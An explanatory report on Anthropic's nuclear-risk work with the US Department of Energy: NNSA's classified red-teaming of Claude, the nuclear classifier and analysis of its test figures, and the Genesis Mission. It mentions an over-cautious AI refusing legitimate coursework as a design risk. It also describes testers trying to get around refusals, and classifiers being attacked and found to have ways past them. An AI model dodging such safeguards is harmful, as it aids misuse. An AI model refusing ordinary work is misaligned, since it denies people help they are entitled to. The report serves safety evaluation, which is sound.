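# Anthropic's work with the US Department of Energy: nuclear-weapons testing of Claude, the nuclear classifier and the Genesis Mission

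## 2024 to early 2025: NNSA begins testing Claude for nuclear-weapons risk

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes Claude, a family of large language models. Since 2024 it has worked with the US Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees the country's nuclear weapons complex. The work began with secret tests of whether Claude could help someone make a nuclear weapon. In August 2025 they announced a nuclear classifier, an AI system that labels nuclear-related conversations as concerning or benign. In December 2025 Anthropic joined the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led federal programme that applies AI to science. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but in October 2026 the company pledged $150 million to the Genesis Mission.

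### Why a nuclear agency does the testing

DOE runs 17 national laboratories. Many of them do open research in fields such as particle physics and materials, while three (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and look after nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, maintains the US stockpile and works to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other states and to terrorists. The people in the US government who know what a bomb-maker would need to ask, and who can recognize a correct answer, probably work for NNSA or at one of its laboratories.

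The tests are red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. With a language model, the tester poses as someone who wants a weapon, asks for help in many different ways and tries to get around the model's refusals. The tester then judges whether each answer is correct and whether it would help a real person past a step where they would otherwise be stuck.

A private company can ask a model questions about nuclear weapons but can properly assess few of the answers. Reactors and bombs rely on largely the same physics, as Anthropic pointed out when it announced the classifier, so a student could easily ask the same question as a proliferator. The detail that makes an answer alarming rather than harmless is often secret under US law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 uses the term "restricted data" for information on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons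 and on the production of the material that goes into them. An engineer without a clearance cannot tell whether such a detail in Claude's answer is correct or a plausible invention, and has no lawful way to look it up. Even a good list of test questions might reveal sensitive information, because it would show which points matter.

Anthropic hires virologists to write and mark its biology tests. For nuclear weapons, according to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), the government did the red-teaming itself because the information was so sensitive. Anthropic provided the model and told NNSA how it identified and reduced risks from other kinds of weapon, and NNSA adapted these methods to nuclear weapons.

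### The pilot

NNSA started with Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle of three models that Anthropic had released in March 2024. Its staff began red-teaming the model that April in a computing environment cleared for Top Secret information. In November, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that Anthropic had prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model, one of the most capable then available, had run in a Top Secret environment.

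On a classified system, testers can include secret information in prompts and compare Claude's replies with secret documents. Doing the same on Anthropic's commercial service would be an unauthorised disclosure. The drawback of a classified system is that Anthropic cannot read the transcripts it would learn the most from.

The pilot then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, introduced in June 2024, and was due to run through February 2025. Both models were already in public use when NNSA began testing them, so its findings could shape later safeguards and models but could not have delayed the release of these two. The pilot's aim was also slightly wider than catching misuse. In a February 2025 post, Anthropic described it as finding out how language models might contribute to nuclear security risks "or help to address" them.

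Sources differ by two months on the starting date. Axios gave April 2024, as did Anthropic's announcement of the classifier, which said the company had "partnered" with NNSA that month. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 dates the start of the "formal partnership" to February 2024, as did the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. (A system card reports a model's capabilities and safety tests at release.) The February 2025 post largely explains the difference, because it gives April 2024 specifically as the date of the evaluation in a Top Secret environment. The most likely sequence is an agreement in February and testing from April, with Anthropic sometimes using the April date loosely for the whole arrangement. Claude 3 Sonnet was not released until March, which is consistent with testing starting in April.

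For about seven months the public knew nothing of this. Anthropic disclosed the pilot to Axios in November 2024, and each side supplied a statement. Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, said that American industry was ahead in building frontier models but that the federal government had "unique expertise needed to evaluate AI systems for certain national security risks". She expected the work to help developers in general to build stronger safeguards. Wendin Smith, NNSA's associate administrator and deputy undersecretary for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, called the agency "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation" and spoke of a national security imperative to test whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. (Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion; the "dirty bomb" is the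 usual example.)

Neither official indicated how Claude had performed. Anthropic withheld the findings, citing their sensitivity, but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

### The October 2024 memorandum and the change of president

On 24 October 2024, three weeks before the disclosure, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25. NNSA had already been testing Claude for half a year. The memorandum made nuclear testing of AI, which NNSA had been trying out with one company, a standing task. It remains the most detailed public description of what the government wanted this testing to be.

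In the text that the White House issued, Biden assigned the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He excluded nuclear risk from the institute's testing and assigned it to DOE. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) accordingly described NNSA as leading the red-teaming of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk on behalf of the whole US government.

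The instructions to DOE came with deadlines:

- Within 120 days it was to seek to build a capability for "rapid systematic testing", acting mainly through NNSA. This meant facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use restricted data and secret intelligence on threats. It also meant automated evaluations, an interface for human red-teamers, and the legal and technical means to move a company's model into the facilities quickly and securely.
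- Within 180 days it was to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model, taking no more than 30 days from the moment NNSA had the model at the right level of classification.
- Within 270 days, and every year after that, it was to send the President an assessment with a summary of each evaluation, a recommendation on whether anything needed correcting, and a judgement on whether the testing methods were good enough.

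Biden also asked for tests of models in largely unmodified form and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training) or other changes that might improve their performance. A test of the public version of Claude measures knowledge and safeguards together, so repeated refusals reveal little about what the model could explain to someone who got past the safeguards. For its own biology tests, Anthropic often uses a "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed to see what the model can do without them. In its accounts of the pilot, the company does not say which version NNSA received.

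DOE's recommendations to the President were also to cover steps to prevent unauthorised disclosure of restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act. This looks meant for a case in which a commercial model works out or repeats secret information, which would raise the question of how to guard the model as well as what to tell its users.

These provisions did not require a company to hand over a model, and the 30-day period began only once NNSA had one. All three deadlines fell after 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump was to take office. The first was in late February, around when the Claude pilot was due to end.

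Axios wrote that it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the transition, and described Elon Musk, then close to the president-elect, as hard to predict. Musk had helped found OpenAI because he worried about AI's dangers, and had backed a failed California bill to impose stricter safety rules on large models, but he was also promoting the looser approach of his own company, xAI.

The doubt was reasonable but, for the nuclear tests, proved wrong for at least the first year. On 19 March 2025, two months into the new administration and after the pilot's planned end, Anthropic wrote that NNSA staff "are evaluating Claude in a classified environment". In August it again referred to continuing evaluations. The memorandum lasted until June 2026, when Trump replaced it with his own; the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old text "outdated" and says it burdened the adoption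 of AI. The testing therefore began before the memorandum and continued under a president who had little sympathy for that document. This suggests that the arrangement depended more on the wishes of NNSA and Anthropic than on any instruction from above, which made it resilient in 2025 but left little to keep it going if relations went bad.

### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic's system cards are the main public source on how the tests have developed since, but they cover nuclear weapons only briefly. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk. Anthropic runs no internal evaluations in this area. NNSA evaluates the models and, to protect sensitive information, passes back "only high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic does not publish the results but says they inform safety measures it develops with NNSA. The known example is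 the classifier, which was built from a list of risk indicators that NNSA was able to share.

NNSA withholds the details of its testing from Anthropic, which does not publish the summary it receives. The public therefore does not know the number of tests, the questions, the scores, what result would count as worrying, or whether NNSA has ever found one. The paragraph does not say that NNSA tested Claude Opus 4.6 in particular, or whether the agency gets access to new models before their release.

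Anthropic publishes much more detail where it can, as the rest of the same card shows. In one biology trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to write plans for novel biological work, and those with access to Claude scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. In another trial, experts using Claude wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus and made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have counted the model as dangerous on this measure only if the average had been below 1.8. Publishing these details allows readers to dispute the thresholds or the small samples.

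Government testers sometimes publish their results. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarized findings from joint tests by the British AI safety institute and its American counterpart, which is part of NIST. The model was released in October 2024, while NNSA's pilot was under way. But some results of biological and chemical testing have also gone unpublished. When the American institute's successor spent a week red-teaming Claude Opus 4.6 on biology, Anthropic's card for the model described the exercise but gave no result. In its earlier card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company held back some thresholds and scores for chemical and biological weapons as too sensitive.

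There is good reason to keep the results of nuclear-risk testing secret. Announcing that Claude gets a certain step of weapon design right would tell readers they can trust its answer on that step, which is close to publishing the answer. An overall grade would reveal much less, but neither NNSA nor Anthropic has put one in the system cards.

The gap matters for Anthropic's own safety rules. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company applies stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, with a single set of thresholds covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon. It reaches the higher one if it can substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. The higher threshold is arguably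 more relevant to nuclear weapons, because advice alone cannot get an individual plutonium, while a government may have the material but lack the know-how. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its models fell short of the higher threshold. The evidence it published was about biology, which it says is its main focus. It relies on its partners for the nuclear part, so that part of the judgement rests on tests whose details it has not seen.

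Outsiders also cannot track how nuclear risk changes from one Claude model to the next, because the nuclear paragraphs in the system cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 are almost word for word the same. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under the second of its safety levels and Claude Opus 4.6 a year later under the third. Opus 4.6 had met or passed nearly all the biology thresholds for the third level, and Anthropic warned that its margin for ruling out the fourth was narrowing.

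## August 2025: the nuclear classifier and its offer as a blueprint

Anthropic announced the nuclear classifier on 21 August 2025, sixteen months after NNSA began red-teaming Claude to test how much it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The classifier is meant to detect users seeking that help.

### How Anthropic and NNSA built it

Anthropic compares the classifier to an email spam filter and says joint work on it began at the end of NNSA's first year of red-teaming. NNSA used what its testers had learned to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, meant to separate conversations that may concern weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list's classification level low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it. Neither side has published the list, so outsiders do not know whether an indicator is a topic, a technical detail, a pattern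 of questions or a mixture of these.

Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier that works in real time. To test it, they needed conversations whose correct labels they already knew, so Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, some harmful and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which compared the classifier's labels with the expected ones. Anthropic refined its approach based on NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the process.

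Real conversations would have made the most realistic test, but Anthropic would have had to show its users' private messages to a nuclear weapons agency, and NNSA could not give classified transcripts to a company. Anthropic and NNSA used invented conversations instead. These contained no user data, and NNSA could choose examples that revealed nothing classified. Anthropic says these limits on what a security agency and a private company could share were harder to deal with than the engineering.

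NNSA wrote the indicators, supplied the examples and judged the labels, so the test only measures how closely the classifier reproduces NNSA's judgement on the kinds of conversation NNSA thought of. If the list of indicators omits some route to a weapon, the synthetic prompts probably omit it too, and the classifier's score stays high.

### What the test figures imply

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of synthetic prompts at more than 300. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful ones, produced no false positives, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

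Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmful, but readers can work it out. With no false positives, every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. The overall error rate (3.8%) must then equal the miss rate (5.2%) multiplied by the share of prompts that were harmful:

harmful share = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

If the test used 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier missed 11 or so.

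Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false positives are very rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations has a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them (0.99^80 ≈ 0.45). With a false-positive rate of 3.7%, the chance is still about 5%, the usual cut-off for ruling a value out. The result is therefore compatible with any true rate from zero to nearly 4%. The rate could be even higher if the 80 prompts were not typical of real benign conversations or if Anthropic had already tuned the classifier on them. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the synthetic prompts as material for both training and testing, and Anthropic did not say whether it held back a fresh set for the final figures.

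A small false-positive rate matters a great deal when almost all conversations are harmless. Suppose, as a purely hypothetical example, that 10 out of 10,000 nuclear-related conversations are harmful. At a detection rate of 94.8% the classifier catches 9 or 10 of them. The number of false flags among the other 9,990 depends on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are true |
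|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | 9 or 10 | about half |
| 1% | about 100 | 9 or 10 | about 9% |
| 3.7% | about 370 | 9 or 10 | about 2.5% |

The 96% accuracy figure comes from a test in which nearly three in four prompts were harmful, so it is a poor guide to performance on real traffic. In the hypothetical example, a program that labelled everything benign would be 99.9% accurate but would miss every harmful conversation. The classifier could still be very useful at a false-positive rate of 1%, because a person or another system would have to review only 110 conversations instead of 10,000.

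With a miss rate of one in twenty, a careless user who keeps asking will probably trigger the classifier eventually, but a user who has found a disguise that works can keep using it. The published detection rate is an average over prompts that Anthropic called "clear examples", so it gives little idea of how well the classifier detects disguised ones.

### The classifier on real conversations

When Anthropic announced the classifier, it was already running it on a percentage of Claude traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It did not disclose the percentage, the number of flags or the share of flags that proved correct. It said real traffic was more complex and surprising than the test data but the classifier still performed well, and it gave two examples.

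In one case, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about the news, after events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons (Anthropic probably meant the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025). A second check, hierarchical summarization, identified these conversations as harmless by condensing individual conversations and reviewing many flagged ones together. A question about uranium enrichment might look suspicious alone, but it looks like a reaction to the headlines when many similar questions are asked in the same week.

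In the same announcement, Anthropic had said that the lack of false positives in the test suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". That list does not include news, but the episode shows how easily real use can produce a kind of benign conversation that the prompt-writers had not thought of. Hierarchical summarization, the remedy, can clear a false flag, but it cannot recover a harmful conversation that the classifier never flagged. It might also clear a real attempt that resembled the harmless conversations around it. Anthropic has not published an error rate for the two checks combined.

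In the other example, the classifier correctly flagged deliberately concerning prompts from members of Anthropic's own red team, who were doing routine testing of the company's systems and did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the testers were not writing prompts for the classifier. It is still only an anecdote, because Anthropic did not say how many such prompts there were or whether the classifier missed any. Anthropic also did not report catching an outsider who wanted a weapon, although there may have been none.

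A classifier also protects only the traffic it runs on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

### Flagging and blocking

Anthropic announced a system that flags conversations for review rather than blocking answers from reaching the user. A flagged conversation can continue, though Claude may refuse to answer because of its training, which is a separate safeguard. If the system wrongly flags a student's coursework question, it takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't deny the student help, as blocking would.

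Several reports confused the two. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) described a classifier that could block concerning conversations and gave building nuclear reactors as an example, which is close to the opposite of what NNSA's list was for. Salem's *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (2025) also described blocking. Axios first reported the 5.2% of harmful conversations that the classifier missed as benign ones wrongly labelled harmful, and later corrected this. Anthropic's own wording could add to the confusion, because it explained the need for balance by saying that an over-cautious AI system might refuse legitimate coursework, which is a risk of blocking.

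By 2026 Anthropic had classifiers that block requests involving other dangers. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes real-time classifiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When one of Fable 5's new classifiers is triggered in Anthropic's own apps, an older Claude model answers instead and the user receives a notice. For developers who connect to the model directly, the system blocks the request by default.

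The card has no section on nuclear risk, unlike the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and lists no nuclear classifier among the new safeguards. The company's August 2026 risk report covered autonomy, automated AI research and biological and chemical weapons, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The framework that Anthropic published to comply with a California transparency law still covers radiological and nuclear threats, but the company does not appear to have said whether the nuclear classifier still runs, or on how much traffic.

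### Objections

Gault's *Anthropic Has a Plan* (WIRED, October 2025) contains the fullest criticism of the classifier. Its harshest critic is Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry. The institute summarizes her view of Anthropic's promise as "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She also told Gault that if NNSA failed to get dangerous answers from such a model, this would not prove that NNSA's questions had been thorough.

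She is right about that last inference, but it weakens the case for the red-teaming more than the case for the classifier. NNSA's staff already know what weapons development involves, and could have written a good list of indicators even if all of Claude's answers were useless. The classifier also labels what people are trying to do, so it could usefully identify someone seeking a weapon even if the model couldn't help them.

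It is harder to say whether a model needs secret data to give dangerous help. The best public treatment of this question is Case Lackner and Kara's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), written for a Vienna disarmament centre after workshops with nuclear security experts and AI developers. They think a group that is not a state probably couldn't build a modern nuclear weapon, but might build a crude device using public information. Its main obstacle would be getting the nuclear material. This weakens Khlaaf's premise, because a model could help without knowing any secrets. It also partly supports her conclusion, because a chatbot's help with design adds less if the information is public and the main obstacle is the material.

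Khlaaf also said it was an unsubstantiated assumption that nuclear capabilities would emerge in Claude without further training. Her objection depends heavily on what models could do in 2025, and evidence from that year mostly supports it. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025) describes a workshop where the successes came when experts wrote the prompts and used AI to complement physics-based methods. The participants still saw a need for curated nuclear data and specialized models. They were working on nuclear energy, but a weapons designer would presumably have met the same limits.

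Anthropic responded to the criticism by saying that much of its safety work is building safeguards in advance for risks that future models may bring, and that the classifier was an example. This does not show that Claude was dangerous in 2025, but it makes the capabilities of later models the relevant question. Evidence about those models counts against Khlaaf, at least in neighbouring fields. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, in tests of Claude Mythos 5, expert chemists rated its help with chemical weapons at or near the level of a specialist. In a plant-biology exercise where every team used the model, two of the three teams of generalist biologists outperformed all three teams of specialists, which suggests that the model made up for the generalists' missing expertise.

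Those results do not apply directly to nuclear weapons. The chemists also found that the model made arithmetic errors and invented some quantities, which it stated as confidently as those it had looked up. Mistakes like these could ruin a weapon design, and secrecy makes nuclear answers harder to check against published work. Still, the broad claim that a general-purpose model cannot reach specialist level in a weapons field without special training looks much weaker than it did in 2025. There is no public test of that claim for nuclear weapons, because NNSA keeps its results secret.

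Khlaaf also asked whether largely unregulated companies should have access to sensitive government data at all. For the classifier, NNSA limited that access by writing a list it could safely share, so her concern has less force here than in cases where companies' models work directly with government records.

Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation founded by atomic scientists in 1945, was less hostile. He wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which risk it had in mind. He also warned that because the information is classified, everyone else has to trust the people who decide what goes into the classifier. Neither point depended on what Claude could do in 2025, and both become more pressing as models improve.

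The risk model determines what the classifier should look for. Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack on a nuclear facility into target selection, planning and execution. They expect AI to help most with the first two, by gathering public documents too numerous and technical for most attackers to use. An attacker might ask about floor plans, suppliers and alarm systems without ever mentioning a weapon. NNSA's indicators concern weapons development, so they may not cover such questions. A government that already has nuclear material would instead ask about weapon design. Anthropic has not said which of these users it built the classifier to catch.

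### The blueprint and its take-up

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as a blueprint that any developer could use "in partnership with NNSA". It also wrote of making "these resources available", without saying whether it meant the classifier, the synthetic prompts, NNSA's list or only a description of the method. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. That may be true of the software, but repeating the whole process would also require NNSA to share its indicators and check the results.

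No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the classifier or has built one like it, and NNSA does not appear to have reported a second partner for this work. The agency also dealt with other AI companies. A week after Anthropic's announcement, NNSA (2025) said that its Los Alamos laboratory was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified supercomputer for national security research. NNSA did not mention a shared safeguard.

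Five months after the offer, the Frontier Model Forum published *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a report on workshops it had funded, the same ones from which Case Lackner and Kara drew their paper. The participants concentrated on theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear sites, and set weapons development aside because progress on it would require classified information. The report mentions classifiers "to flag keywords" as one possible safeguard, with a link to Anthropic's work, but reports no member using one. It also suggests that strengthening the security of facilities may be a better use of effort than testing what AI models can do.

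This does not prove that nobody took up the offer. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publishing on AI and nuclear threats can itself be hazardous and says the organisation releases material only after careful review. A company might have adopted the classifier quietly. But it could have kept the details of how the classifier works secret and still said that it has one, as Anthropic did.

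Anthropic's work with two government institutes that test AI is a useful comparison. They are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the American safety institute at NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published three weeks after the nuclear announcement, describes how the company gave both institutes early versions of its safeguards before release. It also gave them models with and without protection, internal documents on how the safeguards worked, and direct access to classifier scores. The testers used these to attack the classifiers repeatedly and found several ways past them. One discovery led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than fix only that flaw.

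Anthropic has described nothing comparable for the nuclear classifier. NNSA attacked the model and then checked the classifier's labels, but neither side has said that government testers tried to get disguised nuclear questions past the classifier. They may have done so in private. Based on public evidence, the classifiers that the two institutes tested were examined much more rigorously. The institutes also had a clear role before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic said in the model's system card that both had tested its abilities and safeguards and would receive a minimally redacted copy of the capabilities report.

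Similar cooperation has also spread to other developers. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to its ChatGPT Agent product in 2025 and let its experts look for security weaknesses. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that officials made the deals because they wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before they reach the market. Anthropic's example may have had little to do with this, since CAISI exists to make such agreements. If NNSA took on more partners, it would have to trust each one with its indicators, and its few specialists would have more work.

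## July 2025 to February 2026: Claude in the national laboratories and the Genesis Mission agreement

On 9 July 2025, six weeks before the classifier announcement, Anthropic said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California would extend Claude from a pilot to its whole workforce of about 10,000 people. Livermore is one of the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and it was preparing to use Claude for ordinary work while NNSA was testing the model for nuclear-weapons risk.

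### Claude at Lawrence Livermore

Livermore's staff received Claude for Enterprise, a version for large organisations that logs use and lets administrators control access. A single query could include hundreds of documents or more than 100,000 lines of code. Anthropic said Claude would support research in nuclear deterrence, energy and materials science. The company's more specific examples included fusion experiments, data from 3D printing, biosecurity simulations and code for supercomputers. In an emergency, Claude would help analyse data from the National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center, which tracks hazardous material in the air after a nuclear, chemical or biological incident.

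Anthropic did not describe any weapons design as part of the "nuclear deterrence" work. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* reported that Livermore would get a service at FedRAMP High, the strictest federal security standard for cloud services, once the government had approved it. Even that standard covers only unclassified data, so the deterrence work was probably general research, coding and paperwork that involved no weapons secrets.

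Livermore had prepared its staff for this with a day of AI demonstrations in March 2025. More than 3,200 of them attended, according to the annual report of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which also mentions partnerships with "major AI companies". Neither the laboratory nor Anthropic appears to have published how many people use Claude there or what they have achieved with it.

Washington Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore* (2025) placed the deal in Anthropic's wider effort to break into federal contracting. The deal also changed Anthropic's position with NNSA, which oversees Livermore, because the agency that judged whether Claude was dangerous now had many people at one of its laboratories using it. The testers and the users are probably different people, but the test results are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether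 the agency's interest in using Claude affects its judgement.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, comparing its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for building a platform that joins government supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI models and automated laboratories. Researchers are to use it to train models on scientific data and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. DOE had 270 days to try to show a first version working on at least one scientific problem. The department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) sets a ten-year target of making American research and engineering twice as productive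 and twice as influential. DOE named three fields: energy, discovery science and national security, which includes keeping the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads the programme.

The order made the work subject to existing budgets. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that broadly supports the mission, found that most of the money came from DOE's regular funding. It also criticized DOE for spreading Genesis across 26 "challenges" when the Manhattan Project had one goal.

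### What Anthropic and DOE agreed in December

IBTimes UK's *US Genesis Mission Leaves Out xAI* reproduced DOE's first list of collaborators, which already included Anthropic. On 18 December 2025 the company became one of 24 organisations with a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of intent to cooperate. The others included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI. The entry requirement was low, since the signatories had either answered a request for information or already had a related project with DOE or its laboratories, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025).

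Anthropic called the agreement a "multi-year partnership" in three domains. In energy, Claude could speed up permitting and help with research on nuclear technology. In the life sciences, it could support drug discovery and early warning of pandemics and biological threats. The third domain was "scientific productivity", where Claude could draw on fifty years of DOE research to suggest new experiments or find patterns that people had missed. Anthropic did not list work on the nuclear stockpile, which is prominent in DOE's own plans, although it had advertised deterrence research at Livermore five months earlier.

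Anthropic's engineers could build three kinds of tool for DOE. The company gave each a one-line definition and no finished example, but it is easy to see how a laboratory might use them:

- An agent is a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal. A materials agent might read old reports on a reactor alloy, simulate a new composition, and use the result to choose the next one to try.
- A Model Context Protocol server is a program that connects Claude to an instrument, database or piece of software in a standard way. With a server for an electron microscope, Claude could request an image of a sample and examine it, without someone having to copy files back and forth.
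- A Claude Skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that Claude loads when a task calls for it. A laboratory could write down once how it reports radiation measurements, with the right units and checks, and Claude would follow that procedure for every user.

Anthropic expressed nearly all of this as a hope. It said that it "seeks to provide" access to Claude and to a team of engineers, and that it "aspires to expand existing arrangements", with "potential future arrangements" as the next stage. It did not give dates, say how many engineers it would provide or list the laboratories involved, and mentioned only a "potential" to affect the work of all 17. Some press coverage was firmer. EnergyNow (2025) reported that Anthropic "will supply" Claude and offer a dedicated engineering team.

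Anthropic and DOE do not appear to have published their memorandum. The best guide to its contents is OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), which describes the memorandum OpenAI signed. OpenAI and DOE agreed on a framework for sharing information and coordinating their work, and left specific projects to possible later agreements. Anthropic's text may differ, since the materials company Radical AI negotiated changes to its own, as its chief executive Joseph Krause told FedScoop in *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. But Krause, who attended that day's White House meeting, also said the participants had not discussed initial projects, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* (2025). Anthropic and DOE therefore probably made no firm commitment in December beyond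 further talks.

Neither Anthropic nor DOE mentioned money when they announced the agreement. DOE had set aside $320 million for the mission the week before. The Institute for Progress describes that money as funding for the platform.

The two sides also announced no safety testing or safeguards. The executive order sets strict security rules for vetting outside partners, cybersecurity and protecting classified or private data. It does not require anyone to test whether the AI models on the platform could help a user make a weapon, or what an agent might do wrong when it controls laboratory equipment. DOE could add such requirements to a later contract, but it announced none when it brought in two dozen organisations in December.

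### How the classifier fits in

Anthropic mentioned the nuclear classifier once in its December announcement, listing it with the Livermore deployment as a past project. The classifier served as evidence that the company and DOE could work together. OpenAI similarly cited work with Los Alamos on how scientists could safely use AI in biology laboratories.

Some of Livermore's staff develop nuclear weapons, and even their unclassified questions about plutonium or high explosives might resemble the conversations that NNSA wanted the classifier to catch. Anthropic would have to exempt these users, accept many false positives, or find some other way to account for who is asking. It did not discuss this problem, and it does not appear to have said whether the classifier runs on the laboratory's conversations. If the classifier did run on them, and Livermore's experts reported its mistakes, Anthropic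 would learn more about false positives than it could from the synthetic test.

The Genesis Mission could also make safeguards more important. If DOE connects models to decades of its own research, even unclassified research, a model can bring together details that are harmless when scattered. That would weaken one argument against the classifier, which was that Claude could not reveal nuclear secrets it had never seen. The department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* includes both making use of historic nuclear data and protecting nuclear materials from proliferation. Work on misuse of the models would fit with these challenges, but Anthropic did not propose it.

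### The dispute over AI in nuclear licensing

Faster permitting was Anthropic's first example of how Claude could help with energy. The company has a stake in faster permitting beyond selling Claude. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028, roughly the output of 50 large reactors, and named regulation among the obstacles. Permitting covers many kinds of approval, including environmental reviews, for which the Department of Energy has a project called PermitAI. Anthropic did not say which kinds it meant. The sharpest disagreement is about licences for nuclear reactors.

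In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue against using generative AI in reactor licensing. (Khlaaf is also the classifier's harshest critic.) In their view, licensing is meant to make the people responsible for a reactor understand and control its risks. Engineers gain that understanding by working through what could go wrong and comparing designs, and the documents record their reasoning. If a model produced the documents directly, they argue, engineers would skip some of the work that makes the plant safe.

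They also expect mistakes that are hard to spot. A model might misstate a dose limit in fluent, official-sounding prose, and even expert reviewers tend to trust a machine's output. Checking the text carefully enough to counter this could take longer than writing it. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a review by NASA researchers, who found no good evidence that language models can write sound safety arguments and warned that automation might "set the human up to fail". The two add that connecting commercial models to reactor designs and fuel-cycle data could expose information useful for making weapons. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal prohibition.

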